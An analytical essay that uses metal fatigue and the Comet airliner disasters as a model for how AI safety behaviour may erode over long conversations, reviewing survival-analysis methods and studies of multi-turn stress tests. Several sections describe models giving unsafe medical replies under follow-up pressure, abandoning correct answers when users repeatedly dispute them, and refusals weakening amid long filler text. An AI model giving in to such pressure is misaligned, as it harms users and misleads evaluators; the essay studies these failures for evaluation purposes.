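# Metal fatigue as a model for the erosion of AI alignment over long interactions

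## Metal fatigue and the claim it suggests about AI

Metal fatigue is the failure of a metal part under repeated loads, or forces, each too small to break the part by itself. An axle that carries a locomotive safely on its first day may snap years later under the same weight, because every turn of the wheel bends it one way and then the other. In May 1842 a broken locomotive axle derailed a train returning from Versailles to Paris and killed at least 55 people. A slowly growing crack causes such failures, though many engineers at the time believed that long use had "crystallised" the iron.

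Developers train language models to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or keeping to an assigned task, and testers often check the result with tests that consist of one message and one reply. If good behaviour wears down over a long exchange as a metal part wears out in use, a model could pass every such test and still fail later, under messages no more forceful than those it handled at the start. Only experiments can settle whether this happens. The comparison with metal also combines several claims that may be true or false separately, and distinguishing them requires some detail about what happens in the metal.

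### Static strength and fatigue

Static strength is the load a part can withstand when it is applied once and steadily. Engineers measure it by pulling a specimen with increasing force until it breaks. To apply the result from a small specimen to a large part, they use stress, the force divided by the area that bears it. At low stress the metal is elastic and springs back to its original shape. At higher stress it stretches permanently, and at its ultimate strength it breaks. A designer who knows these values rates the part for a load that keeps the stress well below them.

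Fatigue happens inside that margin. It begins at a hole, a sharp corner or a flaw in the material, where the stress may be several times the average for the part. Repeated loading makes thin layers of the metal slip back and forth until a tiny crack opens. Each further cycle (one application and removal of the load) lengthens the crack a little, often leaving a microscopic ridge on the broken surface. A longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so growth speeds up. Eventually the stress at the tip exceeds what the material can resist, and the crack runs through the remaining metal at once.

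Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, followed this process on the full-size cabin of a Comet, an early British jet airliner. They submerged the fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised the cabin to flight pressure and let the pressure off, reaching a total of 11,319 cycles, including 747 earlier flights. The first crack, 0.20 inch long, appeared at 5,248 cycles at a rivet hole by a window corner. Over the next 700 cycles it grew to 4.4 inches, and was then growing about 0.009 inch per cycle. Fewer than a hundred cycles later it was about 6.25 inches long and growing 0.1 inch per cycle, and the team stopped to repair the window. At another window, a crack grew from 7.1 inches to about 12 feet in a single cycle.

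The team's most useful finding for the comparison with AI is that about 90 per cent of the fatigue life was already gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. They could see cracks that small only because they had stripped the paint and knew where to look, and they doubted that inspectors would have caught them so early in ordinary service. Cracks also did not always grow steadily. One reached a rivet hole and stopped for more than 1,800 cycles before growing again.

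### The S-N curve and the rules built on it

August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, tested axles systematically between 1858 and 1870 and concluded that the range of the stress mattered more than its peak. Engineers usually summarize such tests with an S-N curve, which plots load size (S) against the number of repetitions a part survives (N). For each point, the tester cycles one specimen at a constant load until it breaks.

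In 1910 O. H. Basquin, working from Wöhler's data, proposed that the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That makes the relation a power law:

S = A × N^b

Here A and b are constants that engineers fit to each material, and b is negative. Solving for the life gives N = (S/A)^(1/b). With b = −0.1, the exponent 1/b is −10, so halving the load multiplies the life by 2^10, or 1,024. A part that breaks after 10,000 cycles at one load would last about ten million cycles at half that load. A part that carries 1.5 times the load its designer assumed would last about 1/58 as long. The law works for lives of roughly ten thousand to a hundred million cycles. At higher loads, each cycle stretches the metal permanently, and engineers use a different relation based on the amount of stretching.

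A part in service meets a mixture of loads, while an S-N curve describes one constant load at a time. Miner's rule bridges the two. Arvid Palmgren proposed it in 1924 and M. A. Miner popularised it in 1945. Each repetition uses up a fixed fraction of the part's life, and the part fails when the fractions add up to one:

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

In this formula, n₁ is the number of cycles the part has undergone at one load, and N₁ is the number it would survive at that load alone. Suppose a part has undergone 10,000 heavy cycles, at a load where it would survive 50,000 cycles, and 300,000 light ones, at a load where it would survive 500,000. The heavy cycles used 0.2 of its life and the light ones 0.6, for a total of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 would allow another 10,000 heavy cycles or 100,000 light ones.

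The rule has two well-known faults. It gives a single number, although the lives of real parts vary. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), experience suggested that structures built to the same drawings and cycled at high stress differ in life by a factor of at least nine. The rule also adds up damage without regard to the order of the loads, which affects how long metal lasts. Light cycles followed by heavy ones can do more harm than the rule predicts, and a heavy load early on can lengthen the remaining life. In one example of crack growth in Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*, periodic overloads quadrupled the life.

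Some materials appear to have a fatigue limit, a load below which repeated loading never causes failure. Engineers have traditionally thought that steel and titanium alloys have one and that most aluminium alloys do not. Tests cannot prove that such a limit exists, because every test ends and a specimen that has not broken by then might have broken later. Tests with far more cycles have broken specimens at loads once thought safe, and some researchers now think that no metal has a true fatigue limit.

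A fatigue crack does not heal when the load stops. A cracked part left on a shelf for a year will still have the same crack. Engineers can blunt the crack by drilling a hole at its tip, or they can fit a patch. The word "fatigue" is misleading on this point because it is borrowed from human tiredness, and tired people recover with rest.

### The Comet

The best-known case of a strength test that failed to reveal a short fatigue life is the de Havilland Comet. On 2 May 1952 it became the first jet airliner to enter passenger service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, where passengers need a pressurised cabin, so each flight pressurised and depressurised the fuselage once. The working pressure difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% higher than in other airliners of the day.

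De Havilland went well beyond the static requirements. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation recorded that British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times the working pressure and not to break below twice that pressure. The company designed for two and a half times and tested to twice. It believed, and the board that set the airworthiness requirements agreed, that a cabin undamaged by double pressure would not fail by fatigue in service. After engineers began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland took the front fuselage section from its earlier tests and, in 1953, repeatedly pressurised it to working pressure. The skin failed at a window corner after 18,000 cycles. The company expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, so the margin looked ample.

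On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people aboard. On 8 April another broke up near Naples after 900, killing 21. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a third Comet into a water tank to simulate further flights. It had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin burst from a window corner after 1,830 simulated ones, 3,060 in all. Wreckage from Elba showed fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of an aerial window in the cabin roof, and the court of inquiry attributed that accident to fatigue. Very little of the Naples aircraft was recovered, so the investigators could say only that the same explanation appeared to apply. They used measurements on the tank aircraft to estimate a stress of more than 40,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the window, in an alloy that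 breaks at about 65,000.

The front section lasted 18,000 cycles because earlier strength tests had made it more resistant to fatigue. Before the fatigue test, it had undergone about 30 static overloads, at up to double the working pressure. At double pressure, the metal at the window corners, the specimen's weakest points, stretched permanently, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. The corners then began each cycle in compression, so the working pressure pulled them to a lower tension than before. Kobayashi and Terada call this leftover compression a compressive residual stress, which has the same effect on fatigue as a lower average stress. No Comet in passenger service had received this treatment, and the one tested in the tank had never been pressurised to more than one and a third times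 its working pressure.

How much of the discrepancy the overload explains is less certain than later retellings suggest. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's inquiry called it a partial explanation for which there could be no direct proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, more firmly attributes the long test life "in large part" to the overload, though it gives that life as 16,000 cycles, leaving out some 2,000 earlier ones. Other differences complicate the comparison. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead near the windows in question, and nobody could say whether this made the structure stronger or weaker. Ordinary scatter could also matter, since 18,000 cycles is about six times 3,060, within the factor of nine that the inquiry thought normal. The test section lasted twenty times as long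 as the Naples aircraft, which is harder to attribute to scatter.

A fatigue test can overestimate a design's life even if the fuselage has had no earlier strength tests. Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure, whereas the investigators in 1954 had also bent the wings to imitate gusts. The pressure-only fuselage lasted about twice as long before its first failure, and its cracks grew at about a quarter of the speed. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the simplifications that make a full-scale test practical are likely to give a longer life than the aircraft would reach in service. British rules changed in 1956 to deal with the overload problem. The new requirement, as quoted by the FAA, was for a repeated loading test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

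### What a conversation changes in a language model

A language model writes by predicting what comes next. It computes a probability for every short piece of text that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same text can lead to different replies.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model responds to a context. Training sets them, and a conversation does not change them. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it produces its next reply, including any standing instructions from the developer, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier replies. A turn is one message to the model and its reply. The context grows with each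 turn, so at turn 50 the model processes the previous 49 turns together with the new message. Running the same model again with an empty context is a fresh start. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, but those notes also reach the model as text in its context.

Training gives a model dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a particular way to a particular kind of context, such as refusing to help with a weapon or admitting ignorance. The first serious difficulty for the comparison with metal is that these dispositions belong to the weights, which do not change during a conversation. A conversation therefore cannot wear a disposition down as 900 flights wore down the skin of an aircraft. Suppose a model refuses a request 39 times and complies on the fortieth. Before the conversation began, the model already had a disposition to comply at the end of that exact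 sequence of text, and the conversation supplied the sequence. "Erosion" in a model can therefore describe only how behaviour changes over a conversation, and any damage must be in the text.

Conversations are easier to experiment on than metal specimens, which break only once. An experimenter can save a conversation at turn 20 and continue it from there a hundred times, or delete one message and see whether the later failure still occurs. The experimenter can also inspect and edit everything the earlier turns left behind, which isn't possible with a crack hidden under paint.

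### What would have to correspond to what

The comparison holds only if each element of metal fatigue has a counterpart in a conversation. The table lists the most natural candidates and the problem with each.

| In metal | In a language model | Where the match is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Static strength: the load a part withstands once | Single-prompt rating: a measure of robustness taken from the model's first reply to isolated prompts | A rating is usually a percentage over many prompts, with no single breaking point |
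| Load: a force on the part | Any content or circumstance that pushes the model away from its intended behaviour | Nobody has an agreed unit for it, and wording that barely affects one model may strongly affect another |
| Cycle: one application and removal of the load | One turn, one example in a long prompt, or one step in a long task | Earlier text stays in the context, so the load never comes off |
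| Damage: lasting change inside the part | Text left in the context that makes later failure likelier | The weights do not change, and deleting the text removes the damage |
| Crack: a local flaw that grows and concentrates stress | A small departure from intended behaviour that makes the next one likelier | Some failures may have no such forerunner |
| Fracture: sudden and final breakage | The first reply that clearly breaks the intended behaviour | The model can still reply, and its next reply may be sound |

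The most serious problem is in the row for the cycle. Fatigue requires a load that is repeatedly applied and removed, but fifty mild messages in one context may be more like fifty weights stacked on a shelf than one weight placed and removed fifty times. If the shelf breaks under the last weight, the cause is overload, and fatigue theory doesn't help explain the failure. Pasting all fifty messages into a single opening prompt, without the replies between them, can help distinguish the two cases. If the model fails as often as it did in the full conversation, its own replies contributed nothing and overload is the better explanation.

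If the full conversation does worse, the model's earlier replies are the best candidate for the equivalent of a crack. A partial concession at turn 10 is part of the model's input at turn 11. Models tend to continue a text in keeping with what it already contains, so one concession could make a larger one more likely, and the larger one would then become part of the input too. This process would resemble metal fatigue more closely than a simple buildup of pressure would, because a fatigue crack is dangerous when its growth causes further growth.

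### Five claims

The statement that a model's good behaviour "fatigues" contains five claims, and some could be true without the others. For example, there can be a regular law of accumulation only if something accumulates, but single-prompt ratings could be misleading even if nothing does.

1. Failures rise with repetition. The more turns, examples or steps a model goes through under load, the likelier it is to have failed at least once. This alone is a weak claim, because anything with a small, steady chance of failing will fail eventually. The stronger version is that the hazard, the probability that the first failure comes at a given turn when none has come before, itself goes up.

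2. The rise comes from accumulated change. Earlier turns leave something in the context that makes later failure likelier, as earlier flights left cracks in the Comet's skin. The natural test gives a model the same final message after 49 turns of pressure and after 49 neutral turns of equal length. If it fails equally often in both, length is to blame and the pressure did not accumulate.

3. The accumulation follows a regular law. In the strict form, the number of turns a model withstands falls as a power of the load, as in Basquin's law, and mixed loads add up as in Miner's rule, whatever their order. Testing this requires a measure of load that does not depend on the failures it is supposed to predict. An engineer can measure the force on an axle before the axle breaks. A researcher who calls a message "heavy" because models tend to fail after it has assumed the law in advance.

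4. It does not heal. Once pressure has had its effect, a stretch of neutral turns leaves the model as likely to fail as before. For metal at rest this is true. For a model it can be true only within one conversation, since a fresh start clears the context and everything in it.

5. Single-prompt ratings miss it. The Comet's cabin survived twice its working pressure in the test and burst at its ordinary working pressure in the air, and the claim is that a rating based on first replies can be just as poor a guide to long use. It can go wrong in two ways. Ratings may be too high for all models by a similar amount, in which case a standard deduction would correct them, much as a safety factor does. Or they may put models in the wrong order, so that the one with the best first replies is among the worst after a hundred turns. No deduction repairs that, and a buyer who compares models by their ratings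 would need a different test.

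## Three reasons why failures rise with repetition

Three processes can make failures pile up as the turns go by, and only one of them resembles metal fatigue.

The simplest reason is independent chance. Every turn carries the same small risk, whatever came before it, so a failure becomes more likely the longer the conversation runs, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. The second reason is accumulated change, in which earlier turns raise the risk of later ones. The comparison with metal fatigue requires this process. The third reason is a mixture of conversations that differ from the start. Some combine a weak model with a difficult subject and fail within a few turns, while others could continue almost indefinitely without failing. The total number of failures rises as the weak conversations fail, even though none of them became weaker along the way.

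The three explanations also call for different remedies. If failures come from accumulated change, restarting the conversation every 20 turns would help. It would not help if each turn carries the same independent risk, because turn 1 is then as risky as turn 50. If the cases are a mixture of weak and strong ones, the useful step is to identify the weak ones.

### Hazard and survival

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, separates these processes by looking at the cases that have not failed yet. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard at turn t is

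h(t) = P(T = t, given that T ≥ t)

Survival, S(t), is the probability of getting through turn t without any failure. A conversation survives only if it gets through each turn in succession, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 5% at turn 1 and 10% at turn 2, survival after two turns is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

Many conversations end before anything goes wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, 30 users then leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 conversations fail at turn 2. The hazard at turn 2 is 6 of 60, or 10%. Statisticians call the 30 abandoned conversations censored, meaning they count for the turns they lasted and then drop out of the calculation. Treating them as permanent successes would make the model look safer than it is.

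The table applies the formula to an invented example of each process. In the mixture, half the conversations have a 10% hazard at every turn and the other half have none.

| Process | Hazard at turn 1 | Hazard at turn 10 | Hazard at turn 100 | Failed by turn 10 | Failed by turn 100 | Failed by turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance: 1% at every turn | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
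| Accumulated change: 0.02% times the turn number | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 1.1% | 63.8% | 98.3% |
| Mixture: half at 10%, half at zero | 5% | 2.8% | 0.0003% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At turn 100, independent chance and accumulated change have produced almost the same number of failures, but their counts differ greatly before and after. A tester who stopped at turn 10 would consider the model with accumulated change by far the safest of the three, yet by turn 200 it has the most failures. The mixture has the most failures early on, then stops failing because every weak conversation has already failed.

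Engineers often describe all three patterns with one formula, which the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull introduced in 1951:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here e is about 2.718. The scale, λ, is the time by which about 63% of cases have failed. The shape, k, determines how the hazard changes:

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and grows in proportion to time when k is 2. The first two rows of the table are close to Weibull curves with shapes of 1 and 2 and the same scale of about 100 turns, so they meet near 63%. According to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*, a shape below 1 describes early-life failures, a shape of 1 random failures and a shape above 1 wear-out. That interpretation works for a batch of nearly identical parts, but it can be badly wrong for a collection of conversations that differ from one another.

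### Safe replies and surviving conversations

Researchers often report the safe-response rate instead of survival. This rate is the share of all replies at a given turn that a judge rates safe, and it estimates how likely the next reply is to be safe. Survival is the chance that nothing has gone wrong so far.

Under independent chance, with prompts of constant difficulty, the safe-response rate in the example stays at 99% on every turn, but survival, the share of conversations with no failure so far, falls to 37% by turn 100. A report that "only 37% of conversations remained safe" would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of erosion. Under accumulated change, the safe-response rate itself falls, from 99.98% at turn 1 to 98% at turn 100.

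In the mixture, the safe-response rate stays at 95% throughout because it still counts conversations that have already failed, so the balance of weak and strong cases never shifts. The hazard falls only because it leaves those conversations out. When a study reports both measures and its prompts stay equally difficult, a falling hazard with a flat safe-response rate therefore suggests a mixture in which the weak cases failed first.

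The safe-response rate can also recover, but survival cannot. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at turn 1, 63.0% at turn 2 and 53.1% at turn 3. The safe-response rate therefore rose by about ten points from turn 2 to turn 3, while survival, the share of conversations with no unsafe reply, fell from 73.6% after one turn to 28.4% after three.

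If unsafe replies had occurred independently at those three rates, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one. Only 71.6% did, so unsafe replies clustered in the same conversations. Differences between models explain at least part of this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply in 96.2% of its conversations and Grok 4.3 in only 24.4%. Clustering would also occur if one unsafe reply made the next more likely. The jump at turn 2 is equally ambiguous, because the second message was a follow-up rather than a repeat of the first and may have been a heavier load.

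### Repetition without wear

One way to rule out accumulated change is to give the model a fresh start for every reply. Broadwater (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using a method borrowed from reliability engineering. Engineers subject electronic parts to heat, vibration or high voltage to expose weaknesses sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing sends a model the same prompt many times and counts the failures, sometimes at a higher temperature, which in a language model is the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each next piece of text.

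Broadwater explicitly assumes no wear and treats every reply as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. Its test is called "accelerated" only because it gathers evidence about rare failures faster. Broadwater describes independence as an approximation, since conditions on the servers that run a model could affect several replies at once.

To calibrate the method, Broadwater repeatedly sampled replies from Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, which failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. For the main comparison, Broadwater tested four models on about 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH, a public collection of safety tests. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model classified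 the replies.

| Result at temperature 0, 100 replies per prompt | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal of a harmful request | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent replies | 0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The ordinary benchmark had scored these two models at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater attributes the contrast to the benchmark's shallowness, but sampling more replies can explain only part of it. Three replies and 100 replies to the same prompt at the same temperature estimate the same average. The larger sample is more precise and catches rarer failures, but its average score should not be systematically lower. On the benchmark's scale, which gives half marks for a missing refusal, the rates in the table imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma. Some other difference between the two tests must explain the rest of the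 gap.

Still, chance alone can make at least one failure likely over many requests. If every request carried GPT-OSS-20B's 1.3% risk of a harmful reply, a user who made 100 requests, each in a new single-turn conversation, would have about a 72% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

Sampling temperature turned out to be a poor counterpart to the heat or voltage that engineers apply. In the main comparison it made little difference to three of the models, while GPT-OSS-20B failed less often at the highest setting, about 3% of the time compared with 8% at zero. Because its effect varies between models, temperature would be of little use as the load in an S-N curve.

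Failures were also very unevenly spread. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a companion paper by Broadwater, reports an average failure rate of 14.4% over three replies. Of the combinations of prompt and model, 81.7% had no failures in three replies, compared with the roughly 63% expected if every combination had shared the same risk. Several prompts produced failures all three times. Some requests are much riskier than others for a given model, so even these one-turn tests contain a mixture of risks.

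### When the weak cases fail first

When members of a group differ in risk, those at highest risk tend to leave first as the group ages, so the pattern for the group can differ from the pattern for every individual in it. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explained this effect in *Heterogeneity's ruses* for groups of people, animals and machines.

A mixture can even hide severe wear. Suppose again that half of all conversations never fail, but let the hazard in the fragile half start at 10% and rise by one percentage point each turn. By turn 20, a fragile conversation that is still going has a 29% chance of failing on that turn. But fewer than 2% of the fragile conversations have lasted that long, so the hazard across all surviving conversations is only 0.5%, down from 5% at the start. An analyst who saw only the combined figures would conclude that conversations become safer as they go on.

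Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, provide a real example of a combined curve that hides differences between models. They adapted a psychology test in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose to wait or to take the smaller reward, which ended the run. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 6.2% took the reward at the first step, and the risk then dropped to a low level. Few individual models followed that path exactly. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly constant risk across steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run. At any given step, the odds of taking the smaller reward were also 8.65 times as high when the model was told to play a child as when it was told to play an adult.

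Of the results, the late peak in two models looks most like wear. The models' written reasons seem to support this, since fatigue, boredom or accumulated effort accounted for 19.7% of the explanations in the last six steps, compared with 10.6% overall. Bogdanov and colleagues doubt that anything was being depleted. They think the models had probably learned how people write about waiting, and that a long wait made such language fit. The models could also see which step they had reached, so the approaching end may have affected their choices.

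Mixtures can hide wear, but they can also produce a power law without it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined models that make many attempts at the same set of problems. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as expected if the attempts are independent. But the average over all problems can follow a power law in the number of attempts if the set contains the right proportion of very hard problems. Even if averaged results show erosion following a power law like Basquin's, that is therefore not enough to show that anything accumulates.

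### Do AI agents tire during a task?

It is hard to recover the individual hazard from combined data, as a dispute over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, shows. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human expert needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard per human-minute roughly explains the results. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes. From that result, a constant hazard predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

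*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 10,664 runs. The success rate declined geometrically, with each additional step multiplying it by about the same factor. It fell fastest on tasks where one early mistake spoiled everything after it. An independent and constant chance of failure at each step would produce this curve even if the agents did not deteriorate.

Ord later abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, whereas fatigue would make it rise.

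Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the conclusion does not follow, because METR's curve compares different tasks, some harder per minute than others. Ord had already raised this point in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that, if tasks share one Weibull shape and differ only in difficulty, a combined shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task. The risk during a task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. By the same argument, a geometric decline, which has a combined shape of 1, could hide a hazard that rises within each task.

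Running the same task more than once helps show how much tasks differ in difficulty, so that an analyst can correct for it. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks of a certain length. If every task is equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. When Zhao made this correction with METR's data, no interval in the main analyses lay entirely in the range of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five of the strongest models appeared to have a rising hazard. In the newer release, this result was less consistent, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

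Even this correction assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each calculation used the previous result. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain continued to step 96 than when it ended at step 48.

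For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. In S-N curve terms, the tester meant to increase the number of repetitions but also increased the load. Researchers who compare short and long tasks can easily make this mistake and attribute the extra failures to wear.

Zhao's experiments also give direct evidence that the hazard rises. If the risk per step were constant within each chain, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the success rate was about 50 percentage points below that prediction, so at least some chains became riskier in their second half. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to that of a short chain. A new task has shorter lists and lacks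 the model's earlier reasoning, so either difference could explain the improvement. The errors were also arithmetic mistakes within a single reply, and the pattern may be different for a model's refusals or commitments over many turns.

### Time to inconsistency

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 subjects. Keeping only the conversations that began with a correct answer left 36,951 turns of data. The user then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by expressing doubt, claiming expertise or suggesting a wrong alternative. The first incorrect answer counted as the failure, and conversations that lasted all eight turns without one were censored.

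Li and colleagues examined whether changes in the user's messages predicted failure. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between consecutive messages, which they called prompt-to-prompt drift. This distance was zero for messages with identical meaning and increased as their meanings differed more. Cumulative drift was the running total of these distances since the start of the conversation.

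Large jumps between messages were associated with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard was about 4.7 times as high, and in a second type of statistical model the estimated time to failure was about 0.15 times as long. Li and colleagues describe these jumps as abrupt shifts of meaning, but the user in these conversations never changes the subject, and every follow-up disputes the same answer. A large jump may therefore mark a change from one kind of challenge to another, such as from expressing general doubt to naming a specific wrong answer. The more forceful message alone could account for the higher hazard.

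By contrast, conversations with more cumulative drift appeared to last between 1.4 and 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a gradually changing conversation. If so, some kinds of repeated load would strengthen a model, much as the early overloads strengthened the Comet's test section.

Survivorship is a simpler explanation. The running total never decreases, so conversations that last longer tend to end with higher totals. In a simple example, each message differs from the last by 0.3 and the model has a 20% chance of failing at every turn, whatever the wording. A conversation that fails at turn 2 ends with a total of 0.3, and one that lasts eight turns ends with 2.1. Comparing the totals with the lifetimes would make drift look strongly protective, although it has no effect in this example.

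How much of the published result this explains depends on the statistical method. Li and colleagues' first method, the Cox model, compares conversations at the same turn, so the growth of the total over time cannot bias it directly, but selection still can. A conversation that has survived several large jumps by turn 6 probably involves a question on which the AI model is unusually unlikely to fail, and the high total helps identify such conversations. The analysis accounted for subject, difficulty and model, but questions within those categories still differ.

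The second method, an accelerated failure time model, is more exposed to survivorship bias because it uses one summary of drift per conversation. If those summaries stop at the point of failure, longer conversations automatically get higher totals. Li and colleagues treat the agreement between the two methods as a sign that the protective effect is real, but the same bias could have produced both results.

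Another of their results suggests the opposite. The quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, which they defined as the high-risk group, had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. Both findings can be true, because the protective estimate compares conversations whose latest jump was equally large, while the grouping doesn't account for the size of that jump. But together they give little reason to believe that gradual drift makes a model sturdier.

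The study's evidence on whether the risk rises is also less direct than its conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues say they have shown conclusively that the risk is not constant, and they cite a test in which the effect of drift changed over the conversation. That test compares conversations with more and less drift, but it does not measure whether the underlying risk goes up.

In their held-out set of 140 conversations, 88 failed within eight turns, at turn 5.7 on average. If every conversation had the same fixed chance of failing at each turn, 88 failures would average near turn 3.9. If that fixed chance differed between conversations, the average would be earlier still. The late failures therefore suggest that the chance of failure rose as conversations went on. They do not establish that the conversation wore the model down, because the eight kinds of challenge differed in force and the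 later ones may have been harder to resist.

Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the risk of failure over the next two turns. It gave a warning before 76% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that survived. Such a monitor could be useful whatever the cause of the failures, since in a mixture of weak and strong cases it would work by recognising the weak ones. To find out whether drift itself contributes to failure, researchers would have to assign gradual and abrupt sequences of messages at random, end both with the same challenge, and continue every conversation to that point even if the model had already failed.

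## Long contexts without pressure

Even when nobody is pushing the model to misbehave, a long conversation gives it more text to process than a short one and leaves its instructions further back. If length alone changes behaviour, it may explain part of the result when a study finds more failures after 50 hostile turns than after one.

Harmless extra text is at most a steady load, so failures that come from length alone are not fatigue. Metal under a steady load can also fail by creep, in which it stretches slowly at high temperature and may eventually break.

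### Two ways to stop following an instruction

When a model ignores an instruction late in a long context, the instruction may have little effect on its replies, even though it is still in the context. Alternatively, the instruction may still influence the replies, but less than other text that pushes them the other way. People often describe such a model as having lost the disposition to follow the instruction, although its weights have not changed.

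Running the same model without the instruction gives a baseline that helps to distinguish these cases. If the model has only lost track of the instruction, its behaviour should drift to that baseline and stop there, and a reminder should bring back the instructed behaviour. Behaviour that goes past the baseline needs another explanation.

A model can recite a text and still fail to use it, so asking it to repeat the instruction is not a sufficient test. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, gave models the facts of a problem, then up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays, then the question. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) At the greatest length, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short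 versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces, though GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task and Gemini gained six to nine points on a set of maths problems.

It matters for safety whether a behaviour comes from the context or from training. A model can lose track of an operator's rule, because the rule exists only in the context. The habit of refusing dangerous requests comes mostly from training, so there is no instruction in the context to lose track of. But the model still has to recognise that a request is dangerous, and a long context may make that harder.

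### Refusals among filler text

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested refusals directly by adding filler to AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures were unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. The filler ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came either before or after the task. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore.

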